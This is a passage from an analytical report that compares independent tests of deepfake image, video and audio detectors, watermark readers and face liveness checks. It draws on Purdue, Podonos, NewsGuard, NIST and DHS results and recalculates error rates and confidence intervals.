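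The paper's methods section lists 214 fake and 18 real images, but its results fit 200 fake and 32 real. One general-purpose model labelled every image fake and scored 86.2 percent, which is 200 out of 232. The same reasoning gives 141 fake and 32 real videos. The paper's "false acceptance rate" (FAR) was zero for that model, so it must be the share of fakes accepted as real, which is the false negative rate. Lin and colleagues interpret it the opposite way when they write that Hive's FAR of 66 percent on videos shows a tendency to call real videos fake. Hive missed 93 of the 141 fake videos and flagged only 3 of the 32 real ones.

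The next table gives the image results with error counts worked out from the published rates.

| Image detector | Accuracy | AUC | Fakes missed | Real images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality Defender | 93.5% | 0.96 | 11 of 199 | 4 of 32 |
| Is It AI | 89.6% | 0.96 | 24 of 200 | 0 of 31 |
| AI or Not | 89.2% | 0.95 | 24 of 200 | 1 of 32 |
| Always answers "fake" | 86.2% | 0.50 | 0 of 200 | 32 of 32 |
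| Hive | 83.6% | 0.94 | 37 of 200 | 1 of 32 |

Reality Defender had the highest accuracy in the study, 93.5 percent, but this figure covers only images because Lin and colleagues did not test its video detector. A program that flagged every image as fake would have scored only seven points lower. Hive scored below that program, even though it flagged only one real image. The study included so few real images that the false positive rates are very uncertain, and Reality Defender's true false positive rate could be anywhere from about 4 to 29 percent.

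Incode, a company that sells identity checks, came second with 91.1 percent accuracy, again on images. Its software rejects images where it finds no face or only a small one, and the study scored it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.53, barely better than guessing, so its accuracy mostly reflects how many of the images were fake. The published rates imply that Incode wrongly flagged at least 23 percent of the real images it accepted, and possibly most of them.

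Four of the nine image detectors scored below 65 percent, and Lin and colleagues note that several companies in this market claim more than 98. Still, the better products seem to have improved since the 2024 test. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real images passed, was about 88 percent for the most accurate image detector in Deepfake-Eval-2024 and between 91 and 94 percent for the three best in the Purdue test. This measure does not depend on the ratio of fakes to real images, but the two tests used different files, and 32 real images are too few to confirm an improvement.

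Video was much harder to classify. Incode was 77.3 percent accurate, AI or Not 75.1 percent and Hive 44.5 percent, while a program that always answers "fake" would have scored 81.5 percent. AI or Not caught 117 of the 141 fakes but also flagged 19 of the 32 real videos.

Lin and colleagues also tested 12 academic detectors and three from a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. The academic detectors had the highest AUCs, 0.75 on images and 0.74 on videos. The DARPA detectors reached at most 0.57 on images and 0.66 on videos. The academic detectors look only at faces, and their published rates imply that they scored 188 images, of which only 15 were real, so the 0.75 AUC is a rough estimate.

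OpenAI's GPT-5, a general-purpose chatbot model, was the best at ranking real and fake media. Given a one-paragraph prompt asking for a score from 0 to 100, it had an AUC of 0.97 on images and 0.85 on videos, higher than any commercial detector on either. Lin and colleagues suggest that paid chatbots benefit from frequent updates and online searches. The broad definition of "fake" probably also helped, because a chatbot can recognise a cartoon or an absurd scene without finding traces of AI generation. At a threshold of 50, GPT-5 still missed 18 percent of the fake images and 37 percent of the fake videos.

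### Voice detectors

Voice tests often report the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false positives and misses are equally common. A customer using the default setting will usually get worse results.

*Speech DF Arena* (Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on 14 test sets, including In-the-Wild, which has about 38 hours of real and faked English speech by politicians and celebrities. On In-the-Wild, the three commercial detectors had equal error rates of 1.3 percent (Whispeak), 3.9 percent (Resemble AI) and 4.0 percent (Syntra), while twelve open-source detectors ranged from 6.7 to 52.5 percent. But In-the-Wild has been public since 2022, so the vendors could have trained on it. The same three commercial detectors had equal error rates of 10 to 16 percent on a laboratory set from 2024, so old fakes from the internet can be easier to detect than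 recent ones made for a test.

A newer collection was much harder, at least for academic detectors. For *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) gathered 28 hours of speech by 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms, including YouTube, TikTok and Bilibili. All 11 detectors they tested had equal error rates between 40 and 50 percent; guessing would give 50 percent. One of them had scored 0.15 percent on a standard laboratory set from 2019 and 7.3 percent on In-the-Wild, but 49.4 percent on *ML-ITW*. They then trained the same design on each of eight data sets, and the best version still had an equal error rate of 27.7 percent.

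The labels may account for some of these errors. Li and colleagues counted a clip as fake if its video carried a statement that the voice was AI-generated, or if the words clearly did not fit the speaker. They checked the second group against verified speeches. This check can show that a politician never said the words, but it cannot show that AI generated the audio, so a human impersonation would count as a deepfake. They tested no commercial detectors, so their results do not apply to the products that banks and call centres buy.

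The closest thing to a current test of commercial voice detectors is a public leaderboard run by Podonos, which assembled the clips itself. The test has 4,524 short English clips, half of them real speech and half from about 25 speech generators. Podonos keeps the correct answers private and scores every detector at its default threshold. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026), who work for Neural Defend, the company that came first, describe the October 2026 results in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark*.

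| Detector | Who ran it | Clips declined | Real speech flagged | Fakes missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend (both models) | Vendor | 0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Hiya | Vendor | 2.3% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Resemble DETECT-3B Omni | Podonos | 0% | 2.5% | 1.4% |
| Pindrop | Vendor | 0% | 6.2% | 3.7% |
| Hive | Podonos | 0% | 2.4% | 30.5% |
| Reality Defender | Podonos | 17.2% | 53.7% | 3.6% |

Each of Neural Defend's two models made three errors in 4,524 clips, an accuracy of 99.93 percent. Thirteen of the 28 systems on the leaderboard exceeded 95 percent, up from two of eight in May 2026. Under these conditions, the best vendors' claims of 99 percent accuracy hold up, but not every vendor's claims do. Reality Defender, whose image detector led the Purdue test, flagged more than half of the real speech as fake. Its official accuracy of 71 percent excludes the clips it declined, including all those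 shorter than 1.5 seconds. Counting all declined clips as failures would lower its accuracy to 59 percent.

Podonos ran only three commercial detectors itself, and two of them had the worst results of any commercial product. The other vendors ran their own software on the clips and sent in the answers. Since October, vendors have also been able to see their scores before deciding whether to publish them, so some poor results may never appear.

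The clips are also cleaner than the recordings people share online. The real half comes from three public collections of people reading aloud, which vendors may have used for training. Podonos has not yet published results for its telephone-quality versions. Nobody appears to have published a 2026 test of named commercial voice detectors on recordings that circulated online, with their music, background noise and repeated compression. The best available figure for such recordings is still 89 percent, which an unnamed product reached in December 2024 on labels that commercial detectors had helped decide.

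## Deepfake detectors tested on small hand-picked sets

A journalist who tests a detector on a few dozen photographs from known sources already knows which ones are fake, and can alter them in a controlled way to see which changes the detector flags. Such testers usually use the same public tool, at the same default setting, as any other user. But a few dozen images give only a rough idea of a detector's error rates.

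### War photographs, retouched and falsified

In April and May 2026, Blachez and colleagues took 15 authentic images of the war between the United States and Iran from news agencies, newspapers and Google Earth, and used ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok to make two altered versions of each. For the light edit, they asked the chatbot to improve the lighting and blur unnecessary background details. For the heavy edit, they asked it to change the image's meaning, for example by putting smoke over a nuclear site or Iranian markings on a plane. They uploaded all 45 images to the free or cheapest version of five detectors and counted an image as flagged if it scored 50 percent or more.

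The first three columns of figures show how many of the 15 images of each kind the detector flagged. The last two, calculated from the first three, show how many of the 45 verdicts were right, depending on whether a lightly edited photograph counts as genuine or as AI.

| Detector | Authentic | Light edit | Heavy edit | Right, if light edits are genuine | Right, if light edits are AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
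| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 | 22 | 35 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 | 29 | 38 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 | 31 | 42 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 | 35 or 37 | 28 or 30 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 | 31 | 24 |

The five tools flagged authentic photographs ten times in 75 attempts, or 13.3 percent. ScamAI's rate was 40 percent. Hive and Sightengine flagged none, but they caught the fewest heavy edits. Hive's result on heavy edits is uncertain because NewsGuard gives both a count of nine and a rate of 73.33 percent, which would mean a count of 11.

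The ranking almost reverses depending on whether lightly edited images count as genuine or AI. Hive ranks first if they count as genuine and fourth if they count as AI, while ScamAI moves from last to third. ScamAI's co-founder Dennis Ng told NewsGuard that the company aims to flag any photograph that has passed through an AI filter, so 14 flags out of 15 is a good result by its definition. None of the five tools indicates to users how much editing triggers a flag.

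ScamAI's six false flags are harder to reconcile with its advertised accuracy of 95.3 percent. Even if half the images in the company's own test were genuine and every error was a false flag, the false positive rate would be 9.4 percent, less than a quarter of the rate on the war photographs. Ng said that detectors generally need high resolution to recognise a real image. ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, said that the blur, high contrast and unusual lighting of conflict photographs can cause false flags.

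AI or Not did about as well as it advertises. It classified 29 of the 30 authentic and heavily edited images correctly, and a detector with its claimed accuracy of 98.9 percent would make at least one mistake in 30 images more than a quarter of the time. The results don't contradict Sightengine's claim of 98.3 percent accuracy, but only because that figure covers real images and pictures generated from a text prompt, not edited photographs. Its founder said the base model looks for fully generated or heavily edited images and that more advanced models can flag lighter edits. Hive cites a 2024 study in which its detector never misclassified human art. That is consistent with its clean record on the war photographs, though art and news pictures are very different.

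### Why a light edit is hard to classify

Four of the five detectors flagged light and heavy edits at similar rates, so their verdicts hardly depended on whether the edit had changed what the photograph showed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Beyond Real or Fake*. An AI model that processes a photograph can destroy the fine traces left by the camera's sensor across the whole picture, even where the content stays the same. Software that looks for those traces will therefore flag a retouched portrait of a real person. Software that looks for oddities in the scene will pass the portrait, but it may also miss a single inserted object in another photograph. The researchers propose four labels instead of two: camera-captured, retouched, tampered and fully synthetic.

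*Deepfakes* (2025) notes that phones now enhance and merge images by default, while the "real" pictures in detector test sets mostly predate this practice. It predicts more false positives as a result.

An ordinary filter can lead a detector to flag a real video as AI-generated. After rumours that the Israeli prime minister Benjamin Netanyahu was dead, he posted a video of himself in a café. Hive rated it 96.9 percent likely to be AI-generated, and social media users cited the score as proof of his death. Other footage from the same café confirmed that the video was authentic. According to Blachez and colleagues, someone had apparently applied a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background.

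Missed edits are at least as common. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 academic detectors and general-purpose AI models on 600 AI-generated or edited images that had circulated online, 20 of them paired with the original photograph. Most missed local edits even when they correctly accepted the original. Someone had submitted one of the pictures, edited to remove two parked vehicles, as evidence of having cleared a fire hazard. The New York Times found the same weakness in commercial tools when it ran more than 1,000 scans on over a dozen detectors and chatbots for *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026). Most failed to flag an altered photograph of an arrested woman that the White House had posted. The tools did better on real images than on fakes, but the article gives no error rates.

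### A hundred difficult images

Deshmukh and colleagues chose difficult images. Their 79 fakes include selfies with only the face replaced, stills from AI video with black bars, and real scenes in which a phone's AI editor altered a small area. The 21 real images are selfies, portraits and casual photographs. Of the 100 images, 78 are at most 256 pixels on the longer side, which removes much of the fine detail that detectors use.

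The researchers tested 36 models: five commercial detectors, seven general-purpose AI models and 24 open-source detectors. They ranked the models by Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) because accuracy is misleading on a set with so many fakes. The table gives the commercial detectors' results, with error counts calculated from the published rates.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Real images flagged | Accuracy | MCC | AUC |
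|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Defend | 77 of 78 | 3 of 21 | 96% | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Reality Defender | 66 of 79 | 2 of 21 | 85% | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| TruthScan | 28 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 49% | 0.32 | 0.92 |
| Hive | 24 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 45% | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Sightengine | 20 of 79 | 0 of 21 | 41% | 0.26 | 0.70 |

Neural Defend, which also led the Podonos voice leaderboard, missed one fake and gave no verdict on another. The researchers queried the product themselves, so the result is independent. It is also strong for such a hard set, although the product flagged three of the 21 real photographs as fake.

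TruthScan and Hive rank images well but classify them badly. TruthScan has an AUC of 0.92, yet at a threshold of 0.5 it missed 51 of the 79 fakes. The AUC alone shows how much a better threshold would have helped. Let J be the largest gap between catch rate and false positive rate that any threshold achieves. At every false positive rate x, the catch rate is then at most x + J, and it cannot exceed 1. The area under the curve is therefore at most 1 − (1 − J)²/2, which rearranges to

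J ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUC))

For TruthScan, this gives a gap of at least 0.61, compared with 0.35 at the threshold of 0.5. For Hive, it gives at least 0.55, compared with 0.30. For Sightengine, the formula guarantees only 0.23, which is below the 0.25 gap at the threshold of 0.5, so its low catch rate may not be due to the threshold.

Lin and colleagues found a similar mismatch on political deepfakes. Four commercial image detectors had an AUC above 0.9, but only two were more than 90 percent accurate.

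Some of the differences come from how Deshmukh and colleagues converted each product's output to a common scale. TruthScan returns both a verdict and a score, but the researchers used only the score, with a threshold of 0.5. Neural Defend runs several checks on each image, and they used the highest result. Using the highest result raises both the catch rate and the false positive rate, and may have contributed to the three false flags.

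The commercial detectors did best on average, with a median Matthews correlation coefficient of 0.32, compared with 0.20 for the general-purpose models and 0.06 for the open-source detectors. One open-source detector was 81 percent accurate, nearly twice Hive's figure. It caught every fake but also flagged 19 of the 21 real images, so it was no use for checking real photographs.

### Investigators and free tools

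In *How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?*, Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues (2026) compared six free tools. Three are AI classifiers that return a verdict. The other three are forensic platforms, which display features such as compression differences across the image and leave the verdict to the user. Two professional law enforcement investigators tested the classifiers on 150 images, 90 of them fake, and the forensic platforms on a separate set of 100, 63 of them fake.

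Before the classifier test, one investigator judged the 150 images by eye, with only a zoom function and no knowledge of the answers.

| | Images | Accuracy | Fakes caught | Real images passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator, by eye | 150 | 94% | 94% | 93% |
| FaceOnLive | 150 | 79% | 70% | 92% |
| BitMind | 150 | 68% | 52% | 92% |
| DecopyAI | 150 | 66% | 48% | 93% |
| Forensically | 100 | 78% | 83% | 70% |
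| FotoForensics | 100 | 74% | 84% | 57% |
| InVID & WeVerify | 100 | 69% | 87% | 38% |

The classifiers rarely flagged a real photograph but missed between 30 and 52 percent of the fakes. The investigators using the forensic platforms instead mistook real images for fakes. With InVID & WeVerify, they judged 23 of 37 genuine images to be fake, partly because strong colours and ordinary recompression also show up in its displays. The two halves of the table cover different images, so the investigator's 94 percent can be compared directly only with the classifiers' results.

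All three classifiers missed all ten images from HeyGen, a commercial service that makes talking avatars. Their results on other generators differed. DecopyAI detected all ten faces made by StyleGAN3 but only one of the ten made by StarGAN2, while BitMind detected four of the ten from each.

The investigator's lead of 15 points over the best classifier is too large to be luck on this set, but it is one person's result. The paper's first version concluded that human evaluators substantially outperform the tools, but Rettinger and colleagues claim only a higher "point estimate" for the investigator in a later conference abstract. Most of the fakes came from older generators. Das reports in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time* that American adults recognised about 71 percent of images from early Midjourney models but only 54 percent from models released since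 2025, close to chance. A trained investigator would presumably do better than the public on recent images too, but nobody has shown by how much.

### When tools disagree

People unsure about a verdict often try a second detector. In the NewsGuard audit, the five tools disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Hive and Sightengine passed every authentic photograph, so the tools disagreed about one only when another tool falsely flagged it. There were ten false flags, so at most ten of the disagreements were about authentic photographs. At least 25 were about edited ones, where the vendors do not share a definition.

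Results can vary even more with audio. In August 2025, the innovation team at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle tested three free tools on ten clips for *Synthetic Audio Detectors Put to the Test*. Hiya got four right, three wrong and three inconclusive. Deepfake Total, from the Fraunhofer research institute, got seven right, one wrong and two inconclusive. The third tool, DeepFake-O-Meter, runs six models at once, and on some clips their estimates of the likelihood that the audio was synthetic ranged from 0.1 to 99 percent.

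Hiya made very few errors on the clean English speech of the Podonos leaderboard. The DW clips included several languages and mixtures of real and synthetic speech. Hiya's overall gauge did not show partial fakes, though a separate bar graph did. DW Innovation discloses that it works with both Hiya and Fraunhofer.

The investigator, judging the images blind, disagreed with FaceOnLive on about 35 of them and was right on 29. Deferring to the tool each time would have corrected about six mistakes and introduced 29 new ones. When the two agreed, they were right 97 percent of the time, only slightly better than the investigator alone.

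Several detectors may also make the same mistake. Thirty-seven percent of the AI images that Yu and colleagues collected were classified as real by at least three quarters of the systems. A photograph that passes four out of five tools may still be fake, especially if it contains a small edit.

### Tests of watermark readers

For the Reuters report *Meta AI image detector fails*, Vyas and Davis (2026) generated 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image and ran them through Meta's own watermark reader. The tool recognised all 40 originals but missed 22 (55 percent) after the reporters cropped each picture to between a third and a half of its size. Meta's website said the tool could identify cropped images. The company replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may remove the signal.

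Laws in California and the European Union have required AI companies to offer tools for detecting their own generators' output since August 2, 2026. Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS looked at 13 companies that make generators and found no dedicated public detector at seven of them. Among the other six, only one company's tool recognised all the images from its own generator.

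Watermark detectors can give inconsistent answers, even though a watermark is either present or absent. When reporters at The Intercept (2026) repeatedly checked one altered White House photograph with Google's detector through the chatbot Gemini, the first answer was that Google's AI had manipulated it and the third was that it had not. Most of the small tests described here ran each image once, so they could not have revealed such inconsistency.

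### What 15 or 21 images can establish

A small test is compatible with a wide range of error rates. If a detector flags six of 15 items, the lower end of the 95 percent confidence interval is the rate at which six or more flags would occur 2.5 percent of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which six or fewer would. The table gives the exact intervals. Where a detector flagged none or all of the items, the whole 5 percent goes on one side.

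| Result | Count | Compatible rates |
|---|---|---|
| ScamAI flags an authentic war photograph | 6 of 15 | 16–68% |
| AI or Not flags one | 1 of 15 | 0.2–32% |
| Hive or Sightengine flags one | 0 of 15 | 0–18% |
| Neural Defend flags a real image in the difficult set | 3 of 21 | 3–36% |
| TruthScan, Hive or Sightengine flags one there | 0 of 21 | 0–13% |
| A free classifier misses a HeyGen image | 10 of 10 | 74–100% |

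Hive had no false positives on the war photographs, but its actual false positive rate could be anywhere from zero, the figure the company cites, to nearly one in five. The test therefore cannot distinguish a good detector from a mediocre one on this measure. ScamAI's false positive rate on such photographs is probably at least 16 percent, well above what its advertised accuracy suggests.

Comparing two tools on the same images takes less data. ScamAI flagged six photographs that Hive passed, and the reverse never happened. If the two were equally prone to false alarms, all six disagreements would go the same way one time in 32. But five tools make ten possible pairs, so one such result could be luck. The difference between Neural Defend's three false flags and Hive's none is weaker evidence, since three disagreements would all go the same way by chance one time in four.

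These calculations also assume a random sample, and neither set is one. All 15 of NewsGuard's photographs concern one war. Deshmukh and colleagues chose theirs to be difficult and describe the set as a stress test, too small to estimate accuracy in use. An editor therefore cannot use ScamAI's 40 percent to predict how many false alarms a picture desk will get in a week.

Small tests are much better at finding kinds of failure than at estimating error rates. Ten images were enough to show that three classifiers miss most HeyGen pictures, and a reporter with a cropping tool needed only 40 to contradict Meta's description of its product. Neither finding needs a representative sample, because the vendor can repeat the test and look for the cause. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that Google's detector described five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with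 AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Five pictures are too few to estimate an error rate, but Google updated the detector.

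## Liveness detectors in government tests and certification

Accredited laboratories test liveness detectors against an international standard, and the United States also has government test programmes. These tests use hundreds of volunteers and thousands of attacks, so they can measure error rates that are beyond the reach of a reporter's test with 45 images.

In a typical presentation attack, someone holds a tablet showing a bank customer's photo up to a phone's camera. In a typical injection attack, the attacker installs a virtual webcam, which is software that imitates a camera, and plays a deepfake of the customer through it. Passive products only analyse images or video, so testers can store one set of these and run every product on it. Active products ask the user to do something, such as turn their head, so each test needs live users and attackers.

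### A confirmation letter, line by line

Many vendors cite a letter from iBeta, an American laboratory that tests products under ISO/IEC 30107-3, the standard that defines APCER and BPCER. iBeta offers three levels of testing, with more elaborate attacks at each. Its director of biometrics signed a Level 2 letter for ID R&D, an American liveness vendor (Audette, 2020).

iBeta, which is accredited through a programme run by NIST, tested version 1.16.0 of IDLive Face, a passive detector that analyses a single frame. The result covers only that version. iBeta ran the test over twelve days in September 2020 on a Samsung Galaxy S8 Plus and an iPhone 6S Plus, which Audette describes as mid-level phones.

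Testers simulated a customer enrolling, without any face matching, so they measured only whether the app accepted a fake as live. The people whose faces they copied cooperated and supplied high-quality photos and videos, which a criminal might not have. Level 2 involves "more expensive and robust methods" of making fakes. The laboratory spent two to four days on each type of attack, so the test does not cover an attacker who spends a month on one.

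On each phone, iBeta made 150 attacks with each of five species and mixed in one genuine attempt for every three attacks. None of the 1,500 attacks succeeded. The standard uses the result for the worst species, so the relevant sample is the 150 attacks with one species on one phone. If those attacks were independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2 percent on APCER, compared with 0.2 percent if all 1,500 were pooled.

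Audette does not name the five species or say how many masks, prints or people iBeta used. Audette writes in the last paragraph that iBeta also calculated the BPCER, the rate at which the app rejected genuine users, and refers readers to the final report for it. The test design implies 500 genuine attempts, but a buyer with only the letter cannot tell how many the app rejected. FaceTec's announcement of its own iBeta result does not give the rate either.

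Even a published laboratory BPCER may not hold for the public. The vendor Identy.io announced in *Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026) that its product rejected no genuine users in iBeta's Level 1 and Level 2 tests. The trade news site Biometric Update reported in *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR's biometric PAD track* that the product rejected 6 percent of them in a 2025 government test.

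### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

At NIST in early 2023, Ngan and colleagues tested 82 prototype algorithms from 45 developers. All were passive and worked from ordinary images alone. The team ran them on NIST's computers, using about 21,000 genuine images and 20,000 attack images that the developers never saw. The attacks fell into nine types. The team disclosed only the types that several developers could already detect, and withheld the others partly to stop developers from tuning their software to them.

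Ngan and colleagues tested how well all 82 algorithms detected impersonation, using five attack types, one of them also in a zoomed-in version. They set each algorithm's threshold so that it rejected 1 percent of genuine images, then measured the share of attacks it missed. The table gives these miss rates, with medians and counts taken from the full rankings. The last column gives the result of adding the scores of four of the better algorithms.

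| Attack | Images | Best | Tenth best | Median | Algorithms that missed every attack | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or tablet | 1,417 | 0% | 0.8% | 40% | 15 | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in | 1,417 | 0.5% | 6% | 41% | 15 | 0% |
| Silicone head mask | 207 | 0% | 6% | 82% | 16 | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 42% | 89% | 13 | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 47% | 90% | 13 | 0.4% |
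| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 59% | 92% | 14 | 10% |

Printed photos and tablets are the simplest attacks in the test. The ten best algorithms missed fewer than 1 percent of them, but the median algorithm missed 40 percent. A buyer who picked a developer at random in 2023 could easily have ended up with software that a printed photo would fool.

Some of the algorithms that missed every attack were better than that result suggests. Ngan and colleagues counted an image that an algorithm failed to process as a rejection. Five algorithms failed to process more than 1 percent of genuine images, so no threshold could bring their rejections down to the 1 percent limit. One of them, from the British company iProov, was therefore recorded as missing every attack of every type. Ngan and colleagues also reported results with each algorithm set to catch 99 percent of attacks. At that setting, the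 iProov algorithm had the best result of all 82 on undisclosed type 1, rejecting 6.9 percent of genuine images. Jabarian and Imas saw the same effect when they put GPTZero under a strict cap.

The zoomed-in images show that some algorithms relied on seeing the edge of the photo or tablet and the attacker's hands, which are usually visible in the ordinary images but not in the zoomed ones. An algorithm by CyberLink, a Taiwanese company, missed 1.6 percent of the ordinary images and 60 percent of the zoomed ones, so it had probably learned to look for these cues. An attacker can defeat such an algorithm by holding the photo closer to the camera.

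None of the 82 algorithms did well when judged by its worst attack type, as the standard does for species. The best, by ID R&D, missed no ordinary photo attacks and 0.5 percent of the zoomed ones, but 42 percent of undisclosed types 4 and 7. Every other algorithm missed more than 42 percent of at least one type. An earlier ID R&D product stopped all 1,500 of iBeta's attacks. The two results are compatible, because the versions, cameras and attacks differed and iBeta's letter gives no threshold. Together they show that a perfect score on five unnamed species is weak evidence of how well a product detects other species.

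Combining four algorithms with different weaknesses cut the worst miss rate from 42 to 10 percent. CyberLink's algorithm missed most zoomed photos but only 1.2 percent of type 7, while ID R&D's did the reverse. The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Ngan and colleagues chose the four after seeing their results on these same images. A bank would also have to license and run all four products.

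Evasion, in which the attacker only wants to avoid recognition, was harder to detect. Only 27 algorithms tried to do so. On undisclosed type 4, the best of them missed 62 percent, compared with 13 percent for the best impersonation detector on the same images. A combination of four algorithms missed 26 percent. On zoomed-in photos, however, the combination did worse than the best single algorithm, missing 15 percent compared with 6 percent.

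Some algorithms did better with a video than with a still from the same session. When set to catch 99 percent of impersonation attacks, one by the Thai developer Kasikorn Labs rejected 19 percent of genuine stills but only 2 percent of genuine videos. An algorithm by Kakao Brain did worse with video, missing 4 percent of attacks compared with 1 percent for stills. These differences are rough estimates because there were only 79 attack videos.

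Ngan and colleagues also compared rejection rates by race and sex, with each algorithm's threshold set to reject about 3 percent of white men. The rates differed between groups, but the pattern varied by algorithm, and no group had consistently higher rates.

These results are for early-2023 prototypes, so they are a baseline and not a guide to current products. The round did not include active checks, special hardware such as depth sensors, or injection attacks. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (Howard, Plesh and colleagues, 2026) lists the 2023 round as NIST's test of such software in its review of earlier evaluations and mentions no later one.

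### Homeland Security's tests with volunteers

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests commercial liveness detectors, including active ones, at a facility in Maryland. It publishes results under code names, and several vendors have since disclosed theirs. DHS ran the first round in 2024 as part of the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD) and the second in 2025 as part of the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR).

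In the first round, DHS accepted six active and fifteen passive systems and recruited 661 volunteers, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*. DHS tested the active systems with live users and attackers, and the passive ones on selfies that staff had already collected. It asked vendors to aim for a BPCER of 1 percent and set a limit of 3 percent for both error rates. If a system failed to respond, DHS counted this as a rejection when the user was genuine, but did not count it as a missed attack when the user was an attacker. It also looked at the worst result across phones and, for attacks, across species.

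No active system met the limit on wrongful rejections. Their BPCERs ranged from 3.5 to 58.6 percent, and the median system rejected 15 percent of genuine users, according to *Understanding the results of DHS S&T's RIVTD biometrics assessment*, also by Biometric Update. Active systems were much better at stopping attacks. The department sorted the attacks into three classes, from A (the simplest) to C (the most sophisticated), and tested each system on one iOS phone and one Android phone. Ten of the twelve system-phone combinations met the limit on class A, and six met it on classes B and C. Two systems stopped every attack, one of them from the French company Idemia.

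Passive systems showed the opposite pattern, doing better with genuine users than with attacks. The median system made no errors on genuine users, and nine of the fifteen met the limit for such errors, though the worst accepted only 62 percent of genuine users. Passive systems met the limit for missed attacks in 21 of 45 combinations of system and attack class. Two systems stopped every attack. ID R&D has identified one of them as its own, but that product rejected too many genuine iPhone users to meet the limit for genuine users. One system in the round missed 88 percent of the screen and printout attacks, while the median missed 2 percent.

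The department then tested six active and twelve passive systems in the 2025 round. The limit on wrongful rejections for active systems was now 5 percent. *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, published by Biometric Update, reports that two active systems met this limit and three met the limit on missed attacks. Eight passive systems met their limit on wrongful rejections, but only one, from the American company Paravision, met the limit on missed attacks.

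The table lists the vendors whose error rates are known from the two rounds.

| System | Round | Genuine users rejected | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision (passive) | 2024 | 0.3% | 3.3% |
| Idemia (active) | 2024 | At least 3.5% | 0% |
| Paravision (passive) | 2025 | Under 0.5% | 1.7% |
| Idemia (active) | 2025 | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| Identy.io (active) | 2025 | 6% | 0% |

These vendors chose to disclose their results, so the table leaves out most of the poor ones. Paravision's 2024 figures come from the company itself. Paravision (2025) advertised the lowest combined error rate of any vendor in that round, although its miss rate of 3.3 percent was just over the department's limit.

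How often a detector rejects genuine customers largely determines what a bank can do with an alert. If one selfie in a hundred is an attack, 1,000 selfies would include 10 attacks. At its 2025 error rates, Idemia's check would catch nearly all of them but would also wrongly reject about 48 genuine customers, so only about one rejection in six would be an attack. At Paravision's rates, about two in three would be. Idemia's check took 23 seconds on average and Paravision's software took 2.3, but the second figure covers only processing time.

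Vendors have described middling results favourably. Incode, an American identity company, advertises the second-lowest miss rate among the passive systems in 2025. Paravision (2026) reports that the next-best passive system had eight times the miss rate of Paravision's own. If both mean the same ranking, Incode's software missed about 14 percent of attacks. Aware, another American company, announced that its passive system stopped every class C attack, but the system still exceeded the limit on missed attacks, so it must have missed too many of the simpler ones.

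Error rates differed most clearly by age. In 2024, active systems wrongly rejected 9 percent of people aged 18 to 45 and 20 percent of those aged 46 and over, a gap that was statistically significant in ten of the twelve combinations of system and phone. The department found no consistent differences by gender, race or skin tone. For any one demographic group, at most two of the fifteen passive systems showed a significant gap. Older users may have more trouble following on-screen instructions in time, which would explain why the problem is concentrated in active systems. Paravision reports that some active systems again did worse with older users in 2025, but it sells a passive product and gains from the comparison.

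### Dim rooms and unsupervised selfies

The passive systems in the 2024 round had an easier task in one respect, because staff had supervised the selfies and lit them well. Howard and colleagues, from the department and its test laboratory, set out to measure how much this had helped. In September 2024, they had 634 paid volunteers take selfies on an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. About half took them with staff guidance, once in office light and once in near darkness. All the volunteers also used an app, without help, that took the picture automatically in good light.

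Howard and colleagues ran the selfies through nine passive systems, eight of them already in commercial use. The vendors had configured the systems to reject 1 percent of genuine users. The table gives each system's BPCER on the phone where it performed worst.

| System | Office light, guided | Good light, automatic | Low light, guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| B | 44% | 24% | 31% |
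| C | 0% | 0% | 66% |
| D | 0% | 21% | 7% |
| E | 0% | 2% | 25% |
| F | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| G | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| H | 2% | 8% | 6% |
| I | 0% | 0% | 5% |
| Systems under 3% | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 |

System C made no errors in good light, but in the dark it rejected two thirds of genuine users on the iPhone, 38 percent on the Pixel and 4 percent on the Galaxy. Only system G stayed below 3 percent throughout. iBeta's letter for ID R&D covers two phones, while a customer may own any of thousands of models.

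To separate the effect of the setting from differences between products and phones, Howard and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the odds of a wrongful rejection, which are p/(1 − p) for a rejection rate p. Low light multiplied the odds by about four and automatic capture by about two. A typical system that rejects 1.4 percent of users in guided office light would reject 2.8 percent with automatic capture and 5.4 percent in low light. The choice of vendor mattered about as much as the light. Systems within one standard deviation of the typical one would reject between 0.3 and 6.3 percent of users in the same setting.

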